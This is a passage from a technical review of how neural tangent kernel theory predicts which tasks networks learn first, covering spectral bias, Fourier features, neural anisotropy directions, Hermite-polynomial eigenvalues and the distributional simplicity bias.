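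The alignment score might order this pair correctly, even though the linearised network's accuracy does not. Nearly a quarter of CIFAR2's label energy lies on ResNet18's top 50 eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues may be many times larger than the 400th. That would give CIFAR2 the higher alignment, despite a long tail of energy at small eigenvalues that the linearised network learns badly. This is only a guess, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not report the alignment of the CIFAR2 labels.

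## Waves of different frequency and boundaries in different directions

Two other families of tasks are easier to picture than the eigenfunction tasks. One consists of waves of different frequency, and the other of flat boundaries that separate two classes of images along different directions. In both families, the order the kernel predicts follows from the network's design, and can sometimes be worked out by hand with a short calculation.

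### Low frequencies first

The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes over a given interval. Almost any function can be written as a sum of waves, where the low frequencies give the broad shape and the high frequencies give the fine detail. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a fully connected network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network had six layers of 256 neurons and trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps of Adam. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The low frequencies appeared first and the high ones last, a tendency they named spectral bias.

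The order stayed the same when they gave the highest frequency ten times the amplitude of the lowest, even though fitting the largest wave would reduce the loss most. They measured each wave as a fraction of its target amplitude. If the waves are roughly eigenfunctions of the kernel, then under the speed law this fraction depends on the eigenvalue and not on the amplitude.

Rahaman and colleagues found signs of the same bias on handwritten digits. They added a wave to the labels as noise and tracked the error against the clean labels. Low-frequency noise caused a lasting increase in this error, while high-frequency noise hardly changed the lowest error reached, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise.

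### The kernel on a circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated how much longer a higher frequency should take. Their inputs are points spaced evenly around a circle. Their network has one very wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and only that layer's weights change in training. For two points separated by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$, its tangent kernel is

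$$K(\theta)=\frac{1}{4\pi}\,(1+\cos\theta)\,(\pi-\theta).$$

The kernel depends only on the angle between the points, not on where they lie. Waves around the circle are therefore its eigenfunctions. For a wave with $k$ cycles, the eigenvalue is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\ \text{ for odd } k\ge 3,\qquad \frac{k^2+1}{(k^2-1)^2}\ \text{ for even } k\ge 2.$$

The second expression also approaches $1/k^2$ as $k$ grows. Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it should grow as the square of the frequency. A wave of frequency 9 should therefore take nine times as long to learn as one of frequency 3. If the network removes 95% of the error at frequency 3 in 100 epochs, it should need 900 epochs to do the same at frequency 9.

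Basri and colleagues tested the rule by training a separate network on each frequency $k$ until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. They then estimated how training time grew as a power of $k$. The last column below uses each estimated power to compare the training times for frequencies 9 and 3.

| Network | Power of $k$ | Time for frequency 9 relative to frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 9 |
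| One hidden layer | 1.94 | 8.4 |
| Five hidden layers | 1.94 | 8.4 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2.11 | 10.2 |
| The same ten-layer design, cross-entropy loss | 2.34 | 13.1 |

The theory doesn't cover the deeper networks or the cross-entropy loss, but the rule still holds fairly well for them. The rule gives only ratios of learning times, so to compare absolute times, Basri and colleagues had to multiply the theoretical curve by a constant fitted to the measurements. The ratios can also be wrong when one network learns two waves at once. In one demonstration, a network learned the sum of a wave of frequency 4 and a wave of frequency 14. It fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs and the whole sum after about 22,000, a ratio of about 440, whereas the rule gives about 12. The two times may reflect different standards of fit, but the order is correct either way.

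The exponent also depends on the dimension of the input. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the theory predicts that learning time grows roughly as $k^3$, and the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. The growth is steeper in higher dimensions.

Removing the biases from a network can break the rule that low frequencies come first. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input. Without biases, the eigenvalue of every odd frequency from 3 upwards is zero, so the network can learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3. This is because a ReLU neuron's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. Without a bias, the first part is a wave of frequency 1, and the second part has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. When Basri and colleagues trained such networks on those odd frequencies, the error hardly fell.

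The derivation also relies on evenly spaced points. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review of methods based on Fourier analysis, notes that the kernel argument yields waves as eigenfunctions when the data are uniform and shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves the kernel unchanged, so it explains spectral bias only in certain situations.

### Changing the order through the inputs

Rahaman and colleagues showed that the shape of the data affects spectral bias. They placed a signal made of waves with frequencies up to 200 on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with a chosen number of petals, and gave the network the two coordinates of each point. With more petals, spectral bias weakened and the network learned the high frequencies sooner. A function that varies slowly across the plane can still change quickly along a winding curve, so the network can fit the same signal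 using lower frequencies in the plane.

Engineers can get a similar effect by transforming the inputs. In computer graphics, a network may store a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Plain fully connected networks produce blurry pictures, since the fine detail lies in frequencies they learn extremely slowly. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, first replaced the position $v$ with a list of waves,

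$$\gamma(v)=\big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1\!\cdot\! v),\;a_1\sin(2\pi b_1\!\cdot\! v),\;\dots,\;a_m\cos(2\pi b_m\!\cdot\! v),\;a_m\sin(2\pi b_m\!\cdot\! v)\big],$$

where the $b_j$ are chosen frequencies and the $a_j$ their strengths. The inner product of two such lists is

$$\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v')=\sum_{j}a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j\!\cdot\!(v-v')\big).$$

For inputs of constant length, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends only on this inner product. The kernel is therefore a function of $v-v'$ alone, and its eigenfunctions on an evenly spaced grid are waves. Their eigenvalues depend on $a_j$ and $b_j$.

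An extreme choice of frequencies reverses the order. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1 and the list contains only the cosine and sine of frequency 10. The network's output must then repeat ten times over the interval, so it can represent frequencies 10, 20 and 30 but not frequency 1, which a plain network would learn first.

In practice, Tancik and colleagues used many frequencies at once to make the eigenvalues fall off more slowly. They trained wide four-layer networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal, with $b_j=j$ and $a_j=1/j^p$, so that a smaller $p$ strengthens the high frequencies. The error at each frequency shrank roughly exponentially, as the kernel predicts. The high frequencies all converged when $p$ was small but essentially never did when it was large. Training loss kept improving as $p$ fell, but error between the training points was lowest at $p=1$. When $p$ was smaller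 than 1, the network fitted the points with oscillations absent from the signal.

The mapping greatly improved networks that each trained on a quarter of an image's pixels and had to fill in the rest. On natural images, random Fourier features raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the squared error to roughly a quarter. On images of text, which have sharp edges, the ratio rose from 18.4 to 30.5 decibels, which corresponds to about a sixteenth of the squared error. The spread of the random frequencies mattered much more than the shape of the distribution they came from. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) confirmed that, in networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the kernel at the start of training closely matches the infinite-width one, and that a smaller spread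 slows the learning of high frequencies.

*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), on networks that imitate physical simulations, points out that widening a network does not change how fast the eigenvalues decay with frequency. Input mappings can flatten the decay, but they work best when the user knows in advance which frequencies matter. Rahaman and colleagues had found something similar when they trained networks to fit a single sharp spike, which contains all frequencies equally. Repeatedly doubling the width helped only a little, whereas adding layers helped a lot.

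Spectral bias is not always worth removing. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) describes it as a useful restraint on overfitting in some tasks but an obstacle in scientific computing, where fine structure matters. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) uses the bias to pick out smooth solutions in theoretical physics. Kernel theory suggests that the bias is stronger with smooth neurons, small learning rates and plain gradient descent. The physics paper trained its networks with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and they still favoured smooth outputs when the neurons were smooth and the learning rate was small.

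### Where the frequency-based prediction fails

The theory of learning from few examples approximates the test error by assuming that $P$ examples are enough to learn the eigenfunctions with the $P$ largest eigenvalues, so that the error is the part of the target that lies along the remaining eigenfunctions. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, found a case where this approximation is wrong. They fitted a fixed kernel, $e^{-|x-x'|/\sigma}$, directly to examples, so a change in the kernel cannot explain the error.

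The inputs are numbers on a line, labelled −1 below zero and +1 above. The density of inputs near zero is proportional to $|x|^\chi$, so when $\chi>0$ there are few examples close to the boundary. For $\chi=1$, the theory predicts that the error falls as $P^{-4/3}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples, but it falls as $P^{-1}$. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10 instead of the predicted factor of about 22.

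The error comes almost entirely from the gap between the last example labelled −1 and the first labelled +1, where the fitted function is nearly a straight line. The error therefore depends on the positions of those two examples, no matter how many others there are, and varies between training sets. The theory assumes that this variation averages out.

Tomasini and colleagues were concerned with the rate of learning, not with comparisons between tasks, but their formulas imply that the order can be wrong too. They also cover targets of the form $\text{sign}(x)\,|x|^{-\xi}$, which rise steeply near zero. The predicted and true errors fall as $P$ to the power of minus

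$$1+\frac{\chi-4\xi}{\chi+2}\quad\text{(predicted)},\qquad 1-\frac{2\xi}{\chi+1}\quad\text{(true)}.$$

For the first task, with $\chi=0$ and $\xi=0$, the predicted and true exponents are both 1. For the second, with $\chi=2$ and $\xi=0.3$, the predicted exponent is 1.2 but the true exponent is 0.8. Given enough data, the theory therefore predicts a lower error on the second task, but the error is actually lower on the first.

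This failure mostly disappears in higher dimensions. For the sign task with $\chi=1$ in ten dimensions, the predicted exponent is 0.183 and the true one is 0.182. The prediction also works in low dimensions if the fit includes a large enough penalty on the kernel norm. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Tomasini and colleagues matched the observed errors by treating the photographs as 35-dimensional, which is well within the range where the predicted and true exponents agree. So this failure is unlikely to make the predicted order of tasks wrong for photographs.

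### Boundaries in different directions

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is itself a pattern of pixels, such as a set of stripes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built a two-class task from each of many such patterns. An image with label $y=\pm1$ is

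$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w,$$

where $v$ is the pattern and $w$ is random noise in every direction except $v$. To classify the image, a network only has to check whether it contains the pattern or its negative.

Rotating the space turns any of these tasks into any other, so they are all about equally hard for logistic regression, which learns one weight per pixel. They also all have the same frequency by the measure that Basri and colleagues used, because each target is a linear function, which on a sphere is a wave of frequency 1. Spectral bias in that sense therefore doesn't predict which task a network learns first.

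Convolutional networks nevertheless performed very differently on the tasks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used stripes of different spatial frequencies as patterns, with 10,000 training images per task and noise three times as strong as the signal. All the networks except LeNet fitted nearly all their training images, but they did well on new images for only some patterns. Even DenseNet, a very large image network, did worse than logistic regression. With weaker noise, some patterns also took far more training steps than others.

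Much of the difference came from pooling layers, which average neighbouring values and keep only some of the results. Several stripe patterns look identical afterwards, so noise in one can hide the signal in another. Pooling also weakens some patterns more than others, which slows learning even if no information is lost. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across patterns, although the networks had more capacity to overfit.

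They called these preferences neural anisotropy directions, or NADs. NADs are perpendicular directions that span the input space, ranked by how readily a given architecture separates data along them. In the 2020 work, they estimated the NADs by measuring how sensitive an untrained network's output is to each pattern, averaged over many random starts. Accuracy then fell steadily from the first NADs to the last.

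Accuracy did not fall steadily as spatial frequency increased. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes NADs as typically aligned with low-frequency patterns, but ResNet18's NADs each combine many separate frequencies, and DenseNet's do not run evenly from low to high. NADs are therefore a better guide to what a convolutional network learns easily in an image than the rough rule "low frequencies first".

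### Deriving the directions from the kernel

In their 2021 paper, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made the definition more precise, by ranking directions according to the number of examples needed to learn each boundary, and derived the ranking from the tangent kernel. They started from the alignment score, the squared length of the average of label times gradient. For a linear target $u\cdot x$, where $u$ has length 1, that average is $\mathbb{E}_x[(u\cdot x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)]$. If the inputs are standard Gaussian noise, a result called Stein's lemma applies: the average of $x$ times a function equals the average slope of that function. The score becomes

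$$\alpha(u)=\|M u\|^2,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla^2_{x,\theta}f(x;\theta_0)\big].$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per weight and one column per pixel. Each entry is a mixed derivative, the rate at which the output's sensitivity to that pixel changes with that weight. If $Mu$ is long, small changes to the weights can make the output much more sensitive to the pattern $u$. A singular value decomposition of $M$ gives perpendicular directions in order of decreasing $\|Mu\|$, which are the kernel's predictions of the NADs.

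For example, a network with two pixels and two weights could compute $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+0.5\,\theta_2x_2$, where the 0.5 stands for a pooling layer that weakens the second pixel. Then $M$ has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The alignments are 1 and 0.25, so if both pixels vary equally, a boundary along the second takes four times as long to learn as one along the first. Without the 0.5, the model is linear regression and has no preferred direction.

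To test real convolutional networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew 10,000 training and 10,000 test images for each predicted NAD. They computed $M$ at a blank image instead of averaging over many images, which made no significant difference in preliminary trials. The signal and the noise had equal strength, so the images varied equally in every direction and nothing in the data indicated an order. As predicted, the networks were more accurate on high-alignment directions than on low-alignment ones.

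The real networks did much better here than their linearised versions, even though the first directions were chosen to suit the linearised ones. On eigenfunction labels, the linearised networks had mostly been ahead. A plausible reason for the difference is that every image here contains the same pattern $v$, so when training turns the kernel towards it, the change also helps on new images. Eigenfunction labels offer no such shared pattern, so the kernel may adapt more to accidental details of the training set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not test this explanation. We can't predict from a matching order which model will be more accurate.

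### Task, data and architecture together

In the two-pixel network, the data can also reverse the learning order set by the architecture. If pixel $i$ has variance $s_i^2$ and the network multiplies it by $m_i$, the kernel's eigenvalue for that pixel is $m_i^2s_i^2$. With equal variances, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.25. If the second pixel has three times the standard deviation of the first, its variance is nine times as large, so the eigenvalues become 1 and 2.25 and the network learns the second boundary first.

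*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias in general is a preference for the patterns along which the data vary most. It finds that the kernel's eigenvectors line up with these patterns in very deep networks near the linearised regime. Its toy example passes one-dimensional inputs through random Fourier features with an adjustable average frequency. The familiar preference for low frequencies corresponds to an average frequency of zero.

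Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the match between data and architecture on CIFAR-10 in 2020. They wrote each photograph as a combination of a network's NADs and reversed the order of the coefficients, so that the first NAD's coefficient moved to the last. This preserves all the information in the photographs and the distances between them. Networks trained on the reversed photographs still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new ones dropped sharply.

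Another experiment showed that the order of the NADs affects which of several clues a network uses. A ResNet18 was trained on photographs with a faint artificial pattern that was enough to reveal the class, then tested on clean photographs. When the pattern lay along the first NADs, accuracy was very low, because the network had relied on the pattern and ignored most of the real content. When it lay along the last NADs, the network generalised almost as if the pattern were absent.

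These experiments used trained networks, whereas the predicted orders come from a kernel fixed at the start of training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) argues that kernel analyses show that spectral bias exists and how severe it is, but give little guidance on how to redesign a network of ordinary width to reduce it.

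## Polynomials of image data

Photographs lack the symmetry that makes a kernel's eigenfunctions on a circle simple waves, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had to compare every pair of 60,000 photographs to find the eigenfunctions. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid these comparisons in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. They approximate the eigenfunctions by polynomials of the pixel values and predict the eigenvalues from the data's covariance, which records how much each pixel varies and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The predicted order also holds for networks that learn features, although the spacing between tasks changes a great deal.

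### Hermite polynomials

Every collection of images has principal directions, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space along which the images' coordinates are uncorrelated. Usually a few of them, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variation. We write $\gamma_i$ for the variance along direction $i$ and $z_i$ for an image's coordinate along that direction, measured from the average image and divided by the standard deviation, so that every $z_i$ has variance 1.

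The simplest functions of an image are the coordinates $z_i$ themselves. The next simplest are squares and products, but a square is not a good building block as it stands. The average of $z^2$ is 1, so $z^2$ overlaps with the constant function, which a network can learn separately. Subtracting 1 removes the overlap. In the same way, $z^3$ overlaps with $z$, and subtracting $3z$ removes that overlap if $z$ follows a bell curve. Continuing like this gives the Hermite polynomials, one for each degree:

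$$h_0=1,\qquad h_1=z,\qquad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\ \dots$$

The square roots scale each polynomial so that its average square is 1. On bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, no two of the polynomials are correlated. Multiplying the polynomials of separate coordinates gives polynomials for several directions. For example, $h_2(z_1)\,h_1(z_3)$ has degree 3.

### The eigenvalue formula

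The method applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product, such as the tangent kernel of a very wide fully connected network. It does not cover a convolutional network's kernel, which also depends on which pixels are neighbours.

If all inputs have the same length, only the inner product matters, and the kernel is a power series in it:

$$K(x,x')=c_0+c_1\,(x\cdot x')+\frac{c_2}{2}(x\cdot x')^2+\frac{c_3}{6}(x\cdot x')^3+\dots$$

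The coefficients $c_0, c_1, c_2,\dots$ depend on the kernel and the length of the inputs, but not on the labels.

Along a single direction with variance $\gamma$, the input is $x=\sqrt\gamma\,z$. The second term of the series is $c_1\gamma\,zz'$, which has eigenfunction $z$ and eigenvalue $c_1\gamma$. The third term is $\tfrac12c_2\gamma^2z^2z'^2$. Since $z^2=\sqrt2\,h_2(z)+1$, this expands to $c_2\gamma^2\,h_2(z)\,h_2(z')$ plus extra terms involving the constant function. If $c_0$ is much larger than $c_2\gamma^2$, these extra terms have little effect, and $h_2$ is nearly an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $c_2\gamma^2$. With two directions, the squared inner product also contains $2\gamma_1\gamma_2\,z_1z_2\,z_1'z_2'$, so the product $z_1z_2$ has eigenvalue $c_2\gamma_1\gamma_2$.

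The general formula is

$$\lambda=c_{\text{degree}}\times\gamma_1^{a_1}\gamma_2^{a_2}\gamma_3^{a_3}\cdots,$$

where $a_i$ is the degree of the polynomial in direction $i$. Karkada and colleagues call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of a solution.

Suppose the data have three directions with variances 1, 0.5 and 0.02, and the coefficients are $c_1=0.1$, $c_2=0.01$ and $c_3=0.001$, each a tenth of the one before. These are, up to a common factor, the coefficients of a Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma^2=10$. The last column below uses the speed law of lazy training, where learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue.

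| Polynomial | Degree | Eigenvalue | Lazy training time relative to $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| $h_2(z_1)$ | 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 2 | 0.005 | 20 |
| $h_2(z_2)$ | 2 | 0.0025 | 40 |
| $z_3$ | 1 | 0.002 | 50 |
| $h_3(z_1)$ | 3 | 0.001 | 100 |
| $z_1z_3$ | 2 | 0.0002 | 500 |

All three quadratics in the two strong directions come before $z_3$, a linear function of the weak direction. Degree is therefore a poor guide to a polynomial's difficulty unless one also knows which directions the polynomial uses.

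### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. They tested three pairings of kernel and image collection: a Gaussian kernel with CIFAR-5m, which has over five million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10; a Laplace kernel ($e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$) with SVHN, which has over 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers; and the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with ImageNet-32, a shrunken version of a large and varied photograph collection. In each case the predicted eigenvalues were close to the computed ones. The predicted eigenfunctions overlapped mainly with computed eigenfunctions of similar eigenvalue.

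They then predicted how the test error of kernel regression, which fits examples using a fixed kernel, falls as examples are added. The prediction requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficient on each eigenfunction. For a target that is itself a Hermite polynomial, the coefficients are known in advance. On ImageNet-32, the predictions matched both the number of examples needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5 and the ratios of these numbers between polynomials.

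For real labels, such as vehicles versus animals or odd versus even digits, they estimated the coefficients from 80,000 labelled images. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and a simple estimate counts some of the target twice. The predictions became reliable only after they removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time. The covariance is enough to rank the polynomials, but predicting performance on a real task also requires a good sample of its labels.

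The formula can predict learning curves more accurately than a direct calculation. When Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions numerically from 25,000 images, the predictions became less accurate as the number of training examples approached 25,000. The smallest eigenvalues of a finite table are distorted, and the formula avoids this because it doesn't use the table. Treating all directions as equally variable, as much earlier theory does, gave poor predictions.

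### When the formula holds

The formula depends on three conditions, and Karkada and colleagues broke each of them on purpose.

The coefficients must fall quickly enough that each one, multiplied by the largest variance, is much smaller than the one before. Otherwise the leftover pieces in the derivation are not negligible, and polynomials of different degrees mix. With a Gaussian kernel on data whose largest variance was about 0.83, the formula failed once the kernel's width $\sigma$ shrank to about 1.

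Some kernels also require the data to vary in many directions. The power series assumes inputs of equal length, and lengths are nearly equal only if no few directions dominate. The relevant measure is the effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2}{\sum_i\gamma_i^2},$$

which equals the number of directions if all variances are the same. The three-direction example has an effective dimension of only 1.85. CIFAR-5m images contain 3,072 numbers each, but their effective dimension is about 9. That was enough for the Gaussian kernel, which works even in one dimension because it is smooth. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide, and it needed about 20. The ReLU tangent kernel was especially sensitive.

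To meet this condition, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances of the SVHN and ImageNet-32 images and scaled every image to the same length. This raised the effective dimensions to about 21 and 40. The good results for the tangent kernel therefore come from processed images, and the formula would probably do worse on raw ones. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, the coefficients also grow without limit at high degrees, so the formula eventually assigns larger eigenvalues to more complicated polynomials. In practice, Karkada and colleagues stopped at a degree between 5 and 10.

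Finally, the data must be "Gaussian enough", a phrase they don't define precisely. The leading coordinates of CIFAR-10 photographs follow bell curves fairly closely. Those of SVHN digits follow them less closely, those of MNIST digits less closely still, and those of a table of mushroom characteristics not at all. Agreement with the formula declined in the same order, though the broad trend held even for the mushroom data. The theory works better on complicated data than on simple data, which is unusual for a theory of learning.

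Karkada and colleagues proved that the formula holds for exactly Gaussian data in two limits, when a Gaussian kernel is very wide and when the coefficients fall very quickly. For the same kind of data, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, proved that the relative error in the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels vanishes as the effective dimension grows.

They also calculated how much uneven variances can reduce the number of examples needed. With $d$ equally variable directions, learning the quadratic part of a target takes on the order of $d^2$ examples. If the variance of the $j$-th direction is instead proportional to $j^{-0.25}$, and the target lies mostly along the high-variance directions, the number drops to the order of $d^{1.5}$. For 1,000 directions, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 examples instead of a million.

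### Training times when networks learn features

The results so far are for fixed kernels, but Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the formula ranks polynomials for networks whose kernels change. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with three layers of weights and 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer, in a setting that produces feature learning. Each network learned one Hermite polynomial, either of Gaussian data or of CIFAR-5m images. Every step used 1,024 examples, and training stopped when the squared error reached 0.1. Each polynomial has an average square of 1, so training removed about 90% of the error.

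The Gaussian data had 200 directions, and direction $i$ had variance $(i+6)^{-1.7}$, so the largest variance was about 300 times the smallest. For these variances, the formula places the quadratic in the strongest direction ahead of the linear function of any direction after roughly the 50th. The test therefore included cases where degree alone gives the wrong order.

To confirm that the networks were learning features, Karkada and colleagues examined the first-layer weights of smaller networks trained on ten-dimensional data. The weights had grown mainly along the directions that the target depends on.

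The eigenvalue predicted the training time well on both kinds of data, but with a different power from the one in the speed law. Time was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$ instead of $\lambda^{-1}$. They then varied the output multiplier, which controls the strength of feature learning:

| Type of training | Time proportional to | Extra time if the eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
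| Lazy | $\lambda^{-1}$ | 10,000-fold |
| Feature learning | $\lambda^{-1/2}$ | 100-fold |
| Extreme feature learning | about $\lambda^{-0.4}$ | about 40-fold |

In all three settings, a smaller eigenvalue means a longer training time, so the predicted order is the same, but the ratios between training times differ. In the three-direction example, $z_1z_3$ takes 500 times as long to learn as $z_1$ in lazy training, but would take about 22 times as long under the square-root law. Someone who used the speed law to estimate training time for the harder polynomials would greatly overestimate it, even after calibrating the law on an easy one.

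This result also helps to explain how a changing kernel can leave the learning order intact. Feature learning sped up the hard polynomials by a far larger factor than the easy ones, but this factor grew only as the square root of the difficulty, too slowly for a hard polynomial to be learned before an easy one.

The compressed spacing makes the order less certain for tasks with similar predicted learning times. If one eigenvalue is twice another, the predicted times differ by a factor of 2 in lazy training but only 1.4 with feature learning, so a smaller deviation from the trend is enough to swap the two. Karkada and colleagues plot the match but do not give a rank correlation.

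The exponent of $-1/2$ was measured, unlike the lazy exponent, which follows from theory. It stayed stable when the researchers changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and variances one at a time. A shallower network took longer to learn, but by the same factor for every polynomial. The researchers suspect that the exponent of $-0.4$ depends on the training settings and has no deeper significance. Most of these checks used a single run per polynomial, because three repeats of the main experiment had given nearly identical times.

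The experiment's design also favours the theory in two ways. First, the networks trained on a continuing supply of examples, so they had little chance to overfit, which seemed to be what hurt ResNet18 on the eigenfunction labels. Second, each target was a single predicted eigenfunction. Targets that combine several polynomials can behave quite differently, because learning one part may help the network learn another.

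### Means first, then covariances

For two equally common classes with labels $\pm1$, the target's coefficient on $z_i$ is the average of the label times $z_i$, which is half the difference between the class means along direction $i$. Its coefficient on $z_iz_j$ is half the difference between the classes in the average of $z_iz_j$, which reflects how the two coordinates vary together. By the eigenvalue formula, linear functions have larger eigenvalues than quadratic ones along any given set of directions, so a network should separate the classes by their means first and by their covariances later.

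Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, had already found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a deep network's improvement in the first few epochs. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed a rule about the data instead of the learned function, in which networks first use the class means, then the covariances, then higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once. They named this the distributional simplicity bias.

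They derived the rule for a single neuron with weights $w$. At the start of training, the weights move along $m$, the difference between the class means. Later they turn towards $C^{-1}m$, where $C$ is the covariance within the classes. The second direction gives more weight to inputs that vary little within a class and so are more reliable.

For example, suppose two inputs have class means of $\pm0.5$ and within-class variances of 1 and 0.1. The first solution weights the inputs equally and, for Gaussian classes, classifies 83% of examples correctly. The second gives the lower-variance input ten times the weight and classifies 95% correctly. The boundary between the classes stays a straight line, so the neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex function.

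For deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest replaced each class with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance, which looks nothing like a photograph. The other two came from image generators, the second more realistic than the first. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on each imitation and on the real photographs, from the same starting weights, and tested each network on real photographs. The network trained on Gaussian noise was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The networks trained on the other two imitations matched the one trained on real photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

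The same pattern appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so random starting weights cannot fully explain it.

Equal accuracy shows that means and covariances are enough to explain early performance, but not that a network trained on real photographs relies on them. To test whether it does, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones.

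In one test, they edited the images of one class as little as possible to make their mean and covariance match those of another class. A network unaffected by the edit would almost never assign these images to the second class. But after 1,024 steps, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, classified over 40% of them as the second class. In another test, they generated random images that shared only the means, or only the means and covariances, of the real classes. Accuracy on the images that shared only means peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on those that also shared covariances. Both usually declined afterwards, often to below chance, as the networks came to depend on higher-order statistics. Network size made little difference.

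Similar results exist outside image classification. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on text stop improving on interactions among a few words or word fragments while they are still learning interactions among many. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that image generators trained to remove noise began to use higher-order correlations between pixels only after about 1,000 training steps.

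Under the eigenvalue formula, a quadratic in strong directions can come before a linear function of a weak one. This suggests that a network should use covariance differences along strong directions before mean differences along weak ones. These experiments can't distinguish this refinement from the simpler rule, because the imitations and edits changed the statistics in all directions at once.

A later experiment complicated the picture. If networks depend on simple statistics early on, then removing those statistics should slow them down. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, edited images so that all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. They scored difficulty by the area under the curve of test loss against the number of training examples, so a higher score means harder learning. On CIFAR-10 images with standardised pixels,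 the scores were:

| Network | Unedited | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Equalising the means made learning harder for every network, though only slightly for ConvNeXt. Equalising the covariances as well made it much harder for the two simpler networks, but ConvNeXt learned the edited images far more easily than the originals.

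The ConvNeXt result partly reflects a flaw in the test. Equalising the covariances requires a different transformation for each class, and these transformations leave traces in the higher-order statistics that reveal the class. In the early epochs, equalising the covariances slowed ConvNeXt and Swin more than any other edit did, as the rule predicts. After about 16 epochs, both models learned to use the traces, and their loss fell sharply.

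The results of another of their methods are harder to reconcile with the rule. This method equalises the means and then removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. It applies the same transformation to every image, so it cannot leave such traces. In most cases it slowed learning less than equalising the means alone, even though it removes more information. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions makes the remaining ones easier to learn, but their test of this was inconclusive.

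## Parities and staircase functions, where the kernel's order fails

The starting kernel ranked single polynomials correctly in the experiments of Karkada and colleagues, but it can get the order backwards for targets that are sums of several terms. In the clearest examples, each input is either +1 or −1.

### Why long products are hard for a kernel

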